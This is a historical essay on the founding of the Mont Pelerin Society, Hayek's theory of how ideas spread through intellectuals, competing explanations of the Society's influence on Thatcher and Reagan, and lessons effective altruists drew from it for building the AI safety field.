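# The Mont Pelerin Society as a model for building the AI safety field

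## The founding of the Mont Pelerin Society and Hayek's plan for changing opinion

The Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek founded the Mont Pelerin Society, an international society of liberal scholars and their allies, in Switzerland in 1947. Its members were liberal in the European sense, meaning that they favoured limited government and trusted markets. They first met when most of Europe was moving towards central planning. About thirty years later, governments in Britain and the United States took up much of their programme.

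That history interests people who work on AI safety because their field also began with a few people whose concerns most experts did not share. AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. The people in it use the term "field-building" for deliberately enlarging such a field through fellowships, conferences, centres and grants. Many of them learned about the Society through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find how to do the most good. The movement was also an early source of people and money for AI safety.

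### From Paris to Lake Geneva

An earlier attempt to form such a group began in Paris in August 1938, when the French philosopher Louis Rougier brought together 26 intellectuals to discuss a book by the American journalist Walter Lippmann on how liberalism might be reformed. Hayek attended, as did three others who would be at Mont Pelerin nine years later: the economists Ludwig von Mises and Wilhelm Röpke, and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. Another participant, the German economist Alexander Rüstow, proposed the word "neoliberalism", which historians still use for the movement to revive and revise economic liberalism against central planning. The group set up a committee and met once more, in January 1939, before the war ended its work, according to *Scaling the Heights* by the Society's former secretary Eamonn Butler (2022).

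The Paris group had never agreed on whether to revive nineteenth-century laissez-faire or to seek a state that actively maintained the conditions for competition. According to an Independent Institute review of the 1947 transcripts, the argument resumed at Mont Pelerin where it had stopped in Paris.

Hayek returned to the idea of an international society in a lecture at King's College, Cambridge, in February 1944, a month before *The Road to Serfdom*, his attack on central planning, made him famous. His fame gave him access to funders, but they gave him no money at first. In *Mont Pèlerin 1947*, Hayek's biographer Bruce Caldwell (2020) traces the negotiations through the surviving letters. In August 1945 Hayek sent a proposal to Harold Luhnow, president of the William Volker Charities Fund, a Kansas City foundation that increasingly backed free-market scholarship. Hayek wanted an "Acton-Tocqueville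 Society", named after two nineteenth-century liberal thinkers, with regular meetings, translations, a journal and perhaps a permanent home. The plan would cost $500,000, and Luhnow turned it down in less than a month.

Money raised for a failed journal saved the project. Röpke had been planning the journal, *Occident*, and Albert Hunold, a well-connected Swiss businessman, had raised part of the money for it. Accounts differ on why it collapsed. One is that the funds were too small. Hunold blamed a publisher who had started a rival title, while Hayek said that Hunold had demanded full editorial control and Röpke had refused. Hunold then offered the Swiss money to fund a meeting instead. Hayek told the participants in 1947 that finding the funds had been "purely accidental", which counts against reading the founding as the first move in a well-laid plan.

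With the Swiss paying for the meeting, Hayek went back to Luhnow in October 1946 with a smaller request, that the Volker Fund pay the Americans' fares. Luhnow agreed within a week. But after seeing the guest list, he wrote in early January that some names had provoked "a violent reaction" among his directors, and he proposed that a committee of four or five people screen the guests. The Fund would pay for the Americans who passed, and the others could come at their own expense.

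Hayek had already sent 54 invitations and hinted in them that travel money would be available. (Butler gives 58, a figure from an older history that Caldwell corrects.) On 17 January he cabled Luhnow the names of eleven Americans. In a letter the same day, he explained that the meeting would barely be worth holding without them, and that the Swiss money might disappear if he postponed it. That left no time to involve a committee, and Luhnow paid for all eleven, ten of whom came.

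Hayek did not give in to Luhnow's pressure over the names, although the historian Angus Burgin writes in *The Great Persuasion* (2012) that he gave way and "quietly excised" the most offensive ones. Caldwell found an ordinary reason for the absence of each of the six Americans who were on the original list but missing from the cable. Two were journalists whose employers would pay, two had declined, one had classes to teach, and the last one's invitation had gone astray in the post. The correction matters for anyone who wants to learn from the case how much a funder can dictate.

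Hayek used the same letter to lower the funder's expectations. He wrote that he did not "expect immediate results" or believe that efforts aimed at them "are likely to change the general trend of opinion". He thought it was urgent that the people capable of working out a philosophy of freedom be able to do it together.

Luhnow's funding gave him some influence over who attended. He asked Hayek to invite eight more people and two observers, and five of those he suggested eventually came. They included Leonard Read, who ran the new Foundation for Economic Education near New York, two of Read's staff, and Loren Miller, Luhnow's adviser. A third member of Read's staff joined late. So about a third of the seventeen people who travelled from America came because of Luhnow or through his circle. But Hayek told Luhnow that the organisers would formally invite only "people who are in the first place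 scholars and writers", so that nobody could suppose business interests had instigated the conference. A DuPont executive whom Luhnow had recommended could have come as somebody's personal guest, but he did not attend.

### Mises, Popper and the guest list

Two of Hayek's friends objected to the list on principle, but for opposite reasons. In *Observations on Professor Hayek's Plan*, a memorandum written on the last day of 1946 and unpublished in his lifetime, Mises (2009) argued that earlier movements against socialism had failed because their founders accepted half of the socialist case. They endorsed minimum wages, cheap credit or protection for industry. He thought that each measure produces results its own supporters dislike, and that they must then either abandon it or keep adding others until the state controls everything. "There is no middle way", he wrote. For Mises, the weak point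 of Hayek's plan was therefore its reliance on men known to favour intervention. He named several in the accompanying letter, calling Röpke an "outright interventionist".

The philosopher Karl Popper wanted a broader group. He wrote to Hayek in January that it should from the start include some people "known to be socialists or to be close to socialism". Hayek took neither man's advice, though both still came to the meeting. He invited liberals who disagreed about the role of the state, including those Mises distrusted, and did not seek out socialists.

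The best figure for attendance at the founding meeting is 39, which both Caldwell and Butler give. The Mont Pelerin Society's own history page gives 36 and describes that as the number Hayek invited, which is certainly wrong. The Mises Institute gives 37. Caldwell explains both lower figures. When Hayek reprinted his opening address in 1967, he listed 36 participants, leaving out three of the four observers. A later editor restored one of the three, which makes 37.

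Twenty of them were economists, and Hayek apologised for having so many. He had also brought in people from *Newsweek*, *Fortune*, *Reader's Digest* and the British weekly *Time and Tide*, along with the editor-in-chief of a large Swedish newspaper, but he asked them to keep everything off the record.

The group met from 1 to 10 April 1947 in a hotel above Lake Geneva. Hayek opened the first working session by distinguishing laissez-faire from the "competitive order" he preferred, in which law and government policy work to keep markets competitive. Aaron Director of Chicago followed with proposals that included antitrust law, a progressive income tax and payments to poor households. Mises attacked nearly all of it that evening, with little support. The Princeton economist Frank Graham replied that the group was looking for a road between "the jungle and the jail". Hayek's secretary took notes,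 and Caldwell found no trace in them of the popular story that Mises called the whole room a bunch of socialists and walked out. The story seems to come from Milton Friedman's recollections.

The society's early members were less sure of themselves than their later reputation suggests. The Nation's *Mountain Views*, a review of Burgin's book, reports his finding that they were almost as critical of nineteenth-century liberalism as they were of planning. Frank Knight of Chicago thought persuasion was a kind of force and had no place in real discussion, and according to Bookforum he worried that Hayek's project was too strident.

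The participants could not agree on a committee's draft, so the London economist Lionel Robbins wrote a shorter and vaguer one, which everyone signed except the French economist Maurice Allais. The Mont Pelerin Society's *Statement of Aims* (1947) disclaimed propaganda, party ties, and any "meticulous and hampering orthodoxy". Its stated aim was to exchange views among people who shared certain broad ideals. They named the society after the place where they were meeting, over Popper's objection that the name was meaningless.

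### How ideas become politics

Hayek had a theory of how a private debating society might change government policy. He had hinted at it in the first session, when he blamed the advance of government control chiefly on his own side's lack of "a consistent philosophy", as quoted in the economist John Taylor's *Foreword* to the published transcripts. He set out the whole argument two years later in *The Intellectuals and Socialism*, an essay for the *University of Chicago Law Review*.

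In Hayek's account, a small number of original thinkers and specialists produce ideas, and a much larger class passes them on. He calls the members of this class intellectuals, or "secondhand dealers in ideas", and includes journalists, teachers, ministers, lecturers, novelists, cartoonists and radio commentators. Scientists and doctors also belong to it whenever they talk about subjects outside their own, as do scholars who become university presidents or run foundations. An intellectual in this sense needs to be able to talk about many subjects and to hear of new ideas before his audience does, but he need not know any subject well or be especially clever.

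Hayek's essay centers on how intellectuals choose which ideas to pass on, since they cannot pass on everything. He argues that intellectuals know too little about any particular question to judge a proposal on its merits, so they judge it by whether it fits the general picture of the world that they regard as modern. An idea therefore gains influence as it becomes more general and abstract, and even as it becomes vaguer, because intellectuals can use a general idea to sort many particular ones. For the same reason, Hayek thinks philosophers have more power over intellectuals than any other scholars do, although their influence is slow and hard to trace.

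Across a whole class, these choices add up to what Hayek calls a climate of opinion, a set of very general preconceptions by which the intellectuals of a period judge new facts and proposals. His main example is engineering, where planning and organisation had been so successful in controlling nature that people concluded the same methods would work on society. Hayek thought this conclusion was false, but admitted that nobody on his side had yet properly explained why, and that until somebody did, a businessman's detailed objections to a particular scheme would count for little.

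Hayek argues that politics responds last, after a delay. A dispute within narrow circles has often settled a question before it reaches voters and parties. Owners and ministers can do little about this, because an editor employs writers for knowledge he lacks and so can direct them only to a limited extent. The writers slant their work towards what they honestly believe. Hayek observes that newspapers owned by capitalists had moved readers towards socialism for this reason.

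Hayek grants that the more intelligent and well-meaning an intellectual is, the more likely he typically is to be a socialist. He explains this as a selection effect. An able person who is content with society can go into business, administration or law, and if he chooses scholarship, he probably does so because he enjoys it, which tends to make him a specialist. An able person who is discontented has fewer routes to influence, and the best of them is teaching or writing. Even if talent were spread evenly across political opinions, the discontented would therefore supply more than their share of gifted intellectuals. Socialism also attracted intellectuals because it offered a complete picture of a future society to argue about, while liberals had won their main demands in the nineteenth century and turned to details.

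In 1949 a liberal economist could still get a hearing from ministers and businessmen, which Hayek considered a handicap. To keep that hearing, the economist had to be "practical" and "realistic", which meant confining himself to current questions. If he speculated about first principles, his patrons began to think him unsound. So he spent his working life on small improvements while other people shaped the general ideas by which the next generation would judge such improvements. Hayek adds that those who limited themselves to what was politically feasible kept finding that even this had become impossible, because opinion had moved and they had done nothing to guide it.

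Hayek's remedy was a "liberal Utopia", a programme whose supporters would state its principles in full, offend powerful interests where the principles required it (he mentions the trade unions), and ignore for the time being what voters would accept. He did not mean a perfect society or a blueprint for one. He thought that free trade could excite people but "reasonable freedom of trade" could not, and he left compromise to the politicians. Mises had said much the same in his memorandum, where he exempted the intellectual pioneer from the concerns of the practical politician. The two men disagreed about what the programme should contain and how much dissent to tolerate among the people developing it.

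### How well the argument holds up

The essay has persuaded many readers, and parts of it deserve to. The selection effect is a real argument, and it does not depend on anyone's politics. The step from the intellectuals to everybody else is less convincing. Hayek writes that once the more active intellectuals have adopted a set of beliefs, the process by which the public comes to accept them is "almost automatic and irresistible", which is a very strong claim that needs evidence.

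Hayek says that socialist ideals governed the thinking of active intellectuals in Germany by the end of the nineteenth century, in England and France by about the First World War, and apparently in the United States after the Second. He does not say how he identified these intellectuals or measured their opinions, and he gives no figure for the delay.

Hayek's argument also has a logical gap. He observes that in every country that moved towards socialism, the intellectuals had moved first, and concludes that where the intellectuals move, the country will follow. To support that conclusion, he would need to look at places where intellectuals took up a doctrine and the public never did, but he doesn't discuss any. His observation could be true even if intellectuals adopted a dozen doctrines in a generation and the public accepted only one.

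The American case is the closest the essay comes to a test, because Hayek wrote before the outcome was known. He says only that American intellectuals would seem to a casual observer to have reached the socialist phase. Once intellectuals reach that phase, he says, experience suggests it is "merely a question of time" before their views govern politics. The United States never adopted a planned economy, and by the 1980s its government was moving the other way. A defender of Hayek could reply that liberals won back enough of the intellectuals in time, which may be true, but it would mean that the process could be resisted.

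William Rappard, the Swiss diplomat who gave the welcoming address at Mont Pelerin, had a different explanation from Hayek's. According to Caldwell's summary, he thought the world had turned away from Adam Smith because thirty years of war and economic disaster had left people exhausted and wanting security more than freedom or growth. If Rappard was right, events changed the minds of both the public and the intellectuals, and the intellectuals may just have changed theirs a little sooner. Hayek's examples don't show which explanation is right, because the dates he gives for England and France fall around a war in which governments took control of much of the economy.

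A second difficulty is that if intellectuals accept only what fits their present picture of the world, they should have rejected a liberal programme in 1949 like any other unfashionable idea. Hayek therefore needs to explain how that picture could change. He looks to better philosophy, an appeal to the imagination, and the young, above all German students who had never known a free society and listened to him with enthusiasm. These suggestions are plausible, but they are much less developed than his account of how opinion spreads once the intellectuals have made up their minds, even though the Society existed to change that picture.

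People who treat the essay as a manual for influence often leave out two of its warnings. The first is against orthodoxy. Hayek writes that any claim that a system of ideas is final antagonises all intellectuals, whatever their views on particular issues. A movement that judges people by their "soundness", meaning how reliably they hold the approved opinions on every point, loses the support that any set of ideas needs to keep its influence. He was thinking of the recent treatment of a book by the late Chicago economist Henry Simons, which critics had called socialist. Hayek disagreed with some of the book but thought it exactly the kind of work that starts a discussion. The warning is also a practical reply to Mises, because almost nobody would have been at the founding meeting if Hayek had admitted only consistent champions of laissez-faire.

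Hayek's other warning is about allies. He quotes the historian Lord Acton, who observed that friends of freedom have always been few and have won by joining with "auxiliaries whose objects differed from their own". Acton thought such alliances always dangerous and sometimes disastrous, because they give opponents fair grounds for complaint. Hayek applies this to money and patronage. A liberal thinker's natural supporters are men of affairs, who often want to protect some feature of the existing order that liberal principles would condemn. If he accepts their help, he will almost certainly lose credit with the intellectuals he depends on to spread his ideas, but refusing it leaves him isolated. Hayek's only answer is to be careful and willing to be unpopular.

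Hayek knew the problem firsthand. Loren Miller had come to Switzerland partly to see whether the Volker Fund had spent its money well, and partly, in Caldwell's account, to find out which participants were "sound" enough to deserve more of it. Miller decided that Hayek was, and within a year he had begun using his connections to bring Hayek to the University of Chicago.

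## How the Society's ideas reached governments, and how much it caused

Hayek moved to the University of Chicago in 1950, and the Volker Fund helped pay his salary there for ten years. It also helped pay Mises's salary at New York University. By the late 1940s the Fund was spending about $1 million a year on free-market projects, according to The Nation. Both admirers and critics trace a path from Mont Pelerin to Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan, with Chicago as the first step. At each step, anyone who wants to copy the Society's success needs to know whether the Society itself, members acting on their own, or people outside it made the difference.

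### Chicago and its donors

According to ProMarket, corporations began supporting the study of law and economics at Chicago in 1946, a year before the Society existed, and continued through the 1950s. In 1956 the Volker Fund sponsored the lectures that Milton Friedman, a Chicago economist and founding member of the Society, turned into *Capitalism and Freedom*, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *William Volker Fund*. On this evidence, individual members and outside donors seem to have mattered more than the Society itself, since Hayek had already won the Fund's attention while he was still planning the Society.

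Some historians suspect that the donors bought a school of economics. *Building Chicago Economics* (2013), a blog review of a book of essays with that title, reads the book's editors as implying that the Chicago School "was bought". Caldwell, who wrote a chapter for the same book, called this "character assassination by innuendo". He also showed that a Hayek conversation the editors had dated to 1950 could not have happened before 1977. His correction removes one piece of evidence that the school was bought, but the donors did make the payments.

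A quarrel just before the founding meeting better illustrates what money could do. Friedman and the economist George Stigler had written a short book against rent control. Leonard Read's Foundation for Economic Education agreed to publish it, and a national real-estate organisation was ready to order 500,000 copies of a much shorter version. But the two economists had written that they would like more equality, and both the foundation and the real-estate organisation feared seeming to endorse redistribution. The foundation added an editorial footnote on the point, which annoyed Friedman and Stigler (Shearmur 2015, *No ‘thought collective’*).

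Money gave other people a say in what the public would read from Friedman and Stigler about equality, though it had not changed what the two men thought. *Reader's Digest* had similarly abridged *The Road to Serfdom*, dropping Hayek's passages on how a minimum wage might be compatible with competition and keeping the polemics about totalitarianism. Customers, many of them companies buying for their employees, ordered a million reprints.

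### Antony Fisher's institute

Antony Fisher, an English businessman, read the abridgement and visited Hayek at the London School of Economics to say he meant to enter politics. Hayek advised him to win over the intellectuals first and leave the politicians for later. *Waging the War of Ideas* (Moore, 2025) dates the visit to 1947, while the biographical entry *Fisher, Antony (1915-1988)* dates it to 1945. On a trip to America in 1952, Fisher visited Read's foundation, which gave him a model for a research institute, and learned about mass poultry farming. His chicken company then paid for the Institute of Economic Affairs, which he founded in London in 1955. Ralph Harris and Arthur Seldon ran it.

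None of this required the Society. Fisher got his strategy from Hayek in person, and the foundation he copied was older than the Society. He attended Society meetings, but the Society was slow to welcome his director, Harris. When an Oxford economist nominated Harris for membership in 1959, Albert Hunold objected that Harris "did not behave like a gentleman" at an earlier meeting, according to minutes that Shammas quotes in *Burying Mont Pèlerin*. Harris joined later and became the Society's secretary in 1967.

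Two weeks after taking office in May 1979, Thatcher wrote to Harris that the institute's work had enabled her party to rebuild its philosophy. "The debt we owe you is immense", she added. Global Dialogue, the magazine of the International Sociological Association, goes much further, crediting the institute with converting the Conservative Party's personnel and putting together Thatcher's election platform. Her letter is good evidence that she valued the institute. But people are often generous with credit in thank-you letters, and she thanked Harris for helping the party rebuild its philosophy, not for putting together its election platform. The stronger claim still needs support, since only a few historians, as Moore points out, have studied the institute's archive thoroughly.

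From about 1975 Fisher helped to start or advise similar institutes, including the Fraser Institute in Canada, the Centre for Independent Studies in Australia and the Manhattan Institute in New York. In 1981 he founded the Atlas Economic Research Foundation, which promoted such institutes. Most of these institutes came too late to explain much about the elections of 1979 and 1980, though they may help to explain why the ideas lasted. The older American organisations did not descend from the Society. The American Enterprise Institute dates from 1943 and Read's foundation from 1946, according to History News Network.

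### The doctrine that won

Burgin's history gives good reason to think that the programme of governments around 1980 did not resemble what Hayek and his friends had set out to produce. This suggests that those governments were not carrying out Hayek's plan.

Burgin's *The Great Persuasion* begins in the early 1930s, when the market's few academic defenders disagreed with one another. In London, Hayek and Lionel Robbins argued that government intervention had caused the slump and that more of it would repeat the pattern. The public wanted something done and stopped listening. In Chicago, Frank Knight, Jacob Viner and Henry Simons denounced the excesses of laissez-faire. They were open, to varying degrees, to public works, progressive taxes, social insurance and vigorous antitrust, which left outsiders unsure what they stood for. The two groups shared no institution and attracted little business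 money. Burgin thinks Hayek learned from this failure. In his 1933 inaugural lecture, Hayek was already saying that economists shape public opinion, but that it takes about a generation.

The founders already had doubts about unrestricted markets when they formed the Society. In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek had accepted maximum working hours, safety regulation, social insurance, and a guaranteed minimum of food, shelter and clothing. John Maynard Keynes, the leading advocate of managing the economy, wrote that he was in "deeply moved agreement" with the book. The founders wanted a philosophy that would both justify markets and define the role of the state, but they never settled on one.

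*Laissez-Faire's Reinventions*, by Rahtz, summarises Burgin's account, in which the movement changed in 1962 with Friedman's *Capitalism and Freedom*. Until then it had criticised laissez-faire, addressed an elite and had minimal effect on policy. Afterwards it openly praised laissez-faire, appealed to the public and influenced governments around the world. Earlier defenders of the market had admitted that it produced losers, but Friedman held that everyone gained. He advised Barry Goldwater's presidential campaign in 1964 and wrote a regular column for *Newsweek*.

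Friedman also proposed specific policies on many issues. Dissent's *The Long Shadow of Mont Pèlerin* lists a fixed rule for the growth of the money supply, floating exchange rates, a flat income tax, school vouchers, a negative income tax that would guarantee everyone a minimum income, and the abolition of the agency that approves new medicines. His *Capitalism and Freedom* got few reviews outside academic journals when it appeared. *Free to Choose*, which he wrote with his wife Rose to accompany a television series, was the best-selling nonfiction book of 1980, according to the Dallas Fed.

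Röpke resigned from the Society in the early 1960s. He complained that it had mostly given up questioning the old free-market faith and that the growing power of economists was making it "ever more stale". Burgin treats the whole history as a decline in which a movement gained influence and lost its ability to criticize itself.

This seriously weakens the claim that somebody carried out a plan. The founders had meant to work out a new liberalism in private and let it spread through the intellectuals. The version that spread was closer to the doctrine many of them had wanted to replace, and Friedman took it to the public himself. A weaker claim is still defensible. According to Jotwell, Burgin argues that the personal relationships and exchanges at the centre of the Society made the later victories possible. Law & Liberty reports that he also traces several major books, including *Capitalism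 and Freedom*, partly to discussions there. An organisation can keep a group together for decades even if its founder has little control over what the members come to believe.

The Dissent review raises a problem with even the weaker claim. If Friedman's doctrine differed so much from Hayek's, the early Society may not explain Friedman. He had joined the National Bureau of Economic Research, which gathered economic statistics, in 1937. His academic case about money rested on *A Monetary History of the United States*, written with Anna Schwartz, which used the Bureau's data and methods and was published with its sponsorship. The review also quotes Burgin's claim that Friedman's rise "portended, and precipitated" the return of laissez-faire. Burgin shows that Friedman's rise foreshadowed this return, but he offers much less evidence that it brought the return about.

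Friedman came to think the Society had outlived its use. Its 1970 meeting drew 330 members and guests. The next year, as president, he called a small group to Montreux and proposed closing the Society after celebrating its twenty-fifth anniversary in 1972, so that a smaller one could replace it. The others voted instead to admit no more than 25 new members a year and to double the dues to $20. In 1987, with Thatcher and Reagan both in office, he complained to Seldon that the Society had become "a large social gathering" and was no longer the intense intellectual community it had been. Shammas allows that some of this may be an old man's nostalgia. But Friedman first tried to close the Society eight years before Thatcher's election, so he can hardly have thought that political victory depended on its meetings.

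### Keeping alternatives ready

In the 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*, Friedman gave his own account of how ideas reach governments. He thought that inertia protects existing arrangements, above all in government, and that only a real or perceived crisis produces substantial change. When the crisis comes, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He believed people like himself should develop alternatives and keep them alive until "the politically impossible becomes politically inevitable" (reprinted in Economic Sociology's *Milton Friedman on the import of crises*, 2023).

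Hayek thought that intellectuals would gradually come round first and that politics would follow almost automatically. Friedman thought a proposal could win without converting most intellectuals. It could stay unpopular for twenty years and still be adopted, provided that it was worked out in enough detail to use and that somebody respectable was still defending it when the existing policy failed. Events would therefore decide the timing. The two theories can be combined, since the climate of opinion may affect which of the available ideas a government picks up in a crisis. But while its ideas are unpopular, a movement following Hayek would work on general philosophy, whereas one following Friedman would work out specific measures, such as a rule for the money supply.

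The 1970s fit Friedman's theory quite well, as one would expect, since he wrote the passage afterwards. Many governments had believed that they could lower unemployment by accepting somewhat higher inflation. In 1968 Friedman argued that the effect would not last. Workers would come to expect the inflation and demand higher wages to match, and unemployment could then rise while inflation stayed high. This combination, known as stagflation, became prominent after 1973. By then his argument had been in print for several years, and its success as a prediction won over economists who would not have been persuaded by a philosophy of freedom.

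The Bretton Woods system, which fixed other currencies to the dollar and the dollar to gold, broke down in the same years. President Nixon stopped converting dollars into gold in 1971, and by 1973 the major currencies were floating. Friedman had long argued for floating rates, but governments abandoned fixed rates when they could no longer maintain them.

The crisis did not favour the Society's ideas at first. In 1971 Nixon also imposed wage and price controls, a direct intervention in market pricing. George Shultz, then his budget director, opposed them and could not understand why he lost the argument so fast. In the conversation that opens the Mont Pelerin Society's *From the Past to the Future* (2020), Shultz told a Society audience that he had found the reason in an archive nearly fifty years later. Arthur Burns, the chairman of the Federal Reserve and a member of the Society, had written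 to Nixon that the economy had changed so much that orthodox policy would no longer work, and had suggested controls.

In a 1981 letter that Shammas quotes, Friedman observed that members with an important role in government had "invariably departed" from the Society's principles. Besides Burns, he named Paul McCracken and Herbert Stein, who had helped to administer Nixon's controls, and Keith Joseph, Thatcher's education minister, who had turned down an experiment with school vouchers. Friedman was a strict judge, and any minister has to compromise, but his list is still some evidence against the view that the Society worked by placing its people in office.

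Reagan did more of what Friedman wanted. By Shultz's account, he abolished the remaining price controls on energy within days of taking office and cut tax rates. He also refused to attack Paul Volcker, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, while Volcker's tight monetary policy caused a recession and led Reagan's party to lose seats in Congress. Shultz called that policy "Milton Friedman-like". But Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, had appointed Volcker in 1979.

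### Rival explanations

The geographer David Harvey attributes the change to class interest. In his account, which Shammas and Dissent both report, wealthy individuals and corporate leaders wanted to organise opposition to the mixed economy. The Society was one of their means of doing so, and its talk of freedom made the recovery of their power look benevolent. The historian Kim Phillips-Fein has documented part of the funding, including how Jasper Crane, a former DuPont executive, raised the money for the Society's first American meeting, at Princeton in 1958. The breadth of the change also favours an explanation like Harvey's, because welfare states came under pressure in so many countries after the 1970s that a few dozen scholars seem too small a cause.

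Shearmur replies that donors such as Crane and the oil magnate J. Howard Pew acted mainly from personal and often religious conviction. He is probably right about their motives, but one of his own examples shows them considering the interests of industry too. As trustees of Read's foundation, Crane and Pew objected to its position that America should simply abolish its tariffs, partly because of the harm to American industry. The foundation discussed the matter only in papers for its trustees. The two men's convictions could be sincere and still agree with industry's interests. Together with the rent-control book and the *Reader's Digest* abridgement, the episode suggests that business money had its effect more by giving some opinions a much larger audience than by buying opinions. That would also help to explain Burgin's puzzle, since a company could more easily hand out Friedman's confident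 doctrine to its employees than Knight's doubts about the morality of profit.

Daniel Stedman Jones puts more weight on luck, arguing in *Masters of the Universe* (2012) that the breakthrough depended on the economic crises of the 1970s and on the willingness of politicians on the left to try new policies. Carter's choice of Volcker fits this argument well, as does Stigler's remark that economists' influence "appears to be powerful only when we support policies ripe for adoption". Caldwell used that remark against historians who give the Society a central role, in a comment that Klein reproduces in *Bruce Caldwell on The Road from Mont Pèlerin* (2010).

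Caldwell was referring to the historians Philip Mirowski and Dieter Plehwe, who describe the Society as the centre of a "thought collective", an organised network of scholars, foundations and institutes that deliberately built a political doctrine over sixty years. Mirowski (2014), in *The Political Movement that Dared not Speak its own Name*, complains that economists in particular refuse to see neoliberalism as a serious intellectual project behind a series of public successes. He also argues that the Society had a "double truth", with one doctrine for insiders and a simpler one for the public. This would explain how Hayek's careful liberalism and Friedman's television series could differ and still be part of one plan.

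Shearmur thinks the Society was much too divided to be a collective of any kind. Popper favoured a guaranteed income, and Michael Polanyi toured Britain lecturing in favour of Keynes. Robbins had become a Keynesian by the time of the first meeting. Röpke and Rüstow wanted the state to protect small farmers, which the stricter free-traders thought incompatible with liberalism. Mises's followers talked of founding their own society, and disagreed among themselves about religion and about whether there should be a state at all. Hayek had hoped that the meetings would produce a series of volumes on contested subjects, but after the first volume the economists preferred to publish in professional journals.

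These well-documented divisions show that the Society did not issue a line for others to follow. They are weaker evidence against a looser version of the thesis, because political movements are often both quarrelsome and well organised, and because most of Shearmur's evidence comes from the early years. A bigger problem for Plehwe and Mirowski's causal claim is that, as Shammas points out, their project assumed from the start that the Society was centrally important, so it cannot also serve as evidence of that importance.

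### Without the Society

Hayek told the Society in 1973, "I do not dare to say that things would have moved very differently" if it had never existed. He said this before the Society's greatest successes. Friedman wrote in his memoirs that it had undoubtedly contributed to the change in opinion. Max Hartwell, the Society's official historian, admitted that the Society itself was not obviously important enough to deserve a history, although many of its members had been influential.

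Some of the changes would almost certainly have happened without the Society. The clearest case is floating exchange rates, since the old system collapsed before anyone had to choose a replacement on principle. Tighter money was also likely, given double-digit inflation and a Federal Reserve chairman appointed by Reagan's opponent. Fisher would probably have founded his institute without the Society too, because he needed only Hayek's advice and his own profits. Privatisation, lower taxes on high incomes and the weakening of trade unions are harder to judge. Governments had more choice about these, so it mattered more which proposals were ready and who was pressing them. Any influence the Society had on policy was most likely in these areas.

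Comparing countries would be one way to find out how much the Society caused, starting with West Germany and Chile, the two cases that Rahtz accuses Burgin of neglecting. The U.S. Intellectual History Blog's *The Great Persuasion and Ideas in History* quotes Rahtz's point that Alfred Müller-Armack, a member of the Society, advised West Germany's economics minister Ludwig Erhard and worked in his ministry soon after the war. Members of the Society reached power there through German politics, and their ideas did not take thirty years to reach government. In Chile, economists trained at Chicago had their chance under a military dictatorship, which did not need to convert voters or intellectuals. The ideas reached Chile through a university, and the Society did not hold a regional meeting there until 1981. Neither case seems to fit Hayek's theory well, and the Society was not clearly necessary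 in either.

Historians could also trace single policies back from the minister who adopted them to the adviser who proposed them and the place where the adviser first encountered the idea. If British or American officials had repeatedly picked up proposals at Society meetings, or from people they knew only through the Society, the case for the Society's influence would be much stronger. The proposals that failed are just as informative. Neither vouchers nor the abolition of drug approval became national policy under Reagan or Thatcher, although Friedman argued for them as skilfully as he did for floating currencies. The evidence so far favours Stigler's view that economists prevail when a policy is already ripe, but nobody has counted the cases properly, and the Society's habit of meeting off the record will make that difficult.

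## What effective altruists and foundations concluded from the case

Historians still disagree about how much the Society caused, but people who wanted to build their own movements have drawn lessons from it, including effective altruists in 2016 and 2017 and a large American foundation in 2018. They broadly agreed that a patient investment in ideas had worked. They relied on much of the same material, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

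### Vaughan's advice

Kerry Vaughan's *What the EA community can learn from the rise of the neoliberals* (2016) gave the effective altruism (EA) community two reasons to study the case. Neoliberals had gone from outcasts to the dominant school in economics in about forty years. He also thought they had done so deliberately, whereas many social movements start because of a political event. Vaughan did not endorse their policies. He warned that successful movements rewrite their own histories, and he offered the case as a source of ideas for readers to test by argument.

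Vaughan's main lesson was about academic influence. He thought that rigorous scholarship also mattered, alongside the money, recruits and attention that effective altruists were tempted to pursue. They had concentrated on people their existing organisations might hire, and he wanted them to foster intellectual talent too, as neoliberal donors had done at Chicago. The last lesson came from Hayek, who argued that a movement should describe the world it hopes to bring about. Vaughan found effective altruists surprisingly timid about this, but he worried that a utopian vision might make them less willing to doubt their conclusions.

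Much of Vaughan's list of tactics comes straight from Hayek's essay, but he adds that the neoliberals had an enemy, socialism, and that it is hard to imagine the movement without one. He also says they had a "natural constituency" in business, since Chicago economists worried about the power of trade unions and thought monopolies fairly harmless. He thought business support was probably crucial in the postwar United States, so it is odd that he puts it last among the tactics and leaves it out of his main lessons. Business support is also harder to copy than patience, because a movement can't simply decide to hold ideas that suit large companies.

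Two of Vaughan's three closing cautions concerned luck and co-option by business. Following Stedman Jones, he noted that the Labour Party might have recovered in the early 1980s if it had chosen a moderate leader or if there had been no Falklands War. As for co-option, governments that professed free-market principles kept rescuing banks and other lenders from their own mistakes, even though the theory forbids such rescues.

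Vaughan's last warning was that an ideology can become immune to evidence. He quoted John Blundell, who ran the Institute of Economic Affairs: "If prosperity correlated highly with socialism I would still be for freedom." Someone who believes this has little reason to check whether markets work. Vaughan linked this attitude to financial deregulation and the 2008 crisis, although he doubted that a single doctrine could explain a crisis so few people had foreseen. He accepted that this risk counted against his own advice about utopias, and recommended using them with care.

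### Where the advice came from

Vaughan says he took all his tactics from the neoliberals' own writings or from *Winning Ideas*, a 2007 working paper by the Oxford scholars Sabina Alkire and Angus Ritchie. Alkire and Ritchie wanted to help a different school of economics, the capability approach, which judges an economy by what people are able to do and be. *Winning Ideas* names five tactics that free-market economists used: they told moral stories, aimed at the people who pass ideas on, built intellectual communities, fostered talent, and waited for the right moment to engage in politics. Throughout, the economists were also good at recruiting vested interests to pay for their work.

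Alkire and Ritchie set aside the economic and political context, though they grant that it "clearly set the stage for change". This is reasonable in a short paper about tactics, but it means the paper cannot show that the tactics mattered more than the context.

Much of their evidence also comes from the movement itself. They draw heavily on a collection of Blundell's essays about the Institute, which Vaughan also used, so his two main sources partly overlap. They do warn that people in politics tend to overestimate the importance of their own work.

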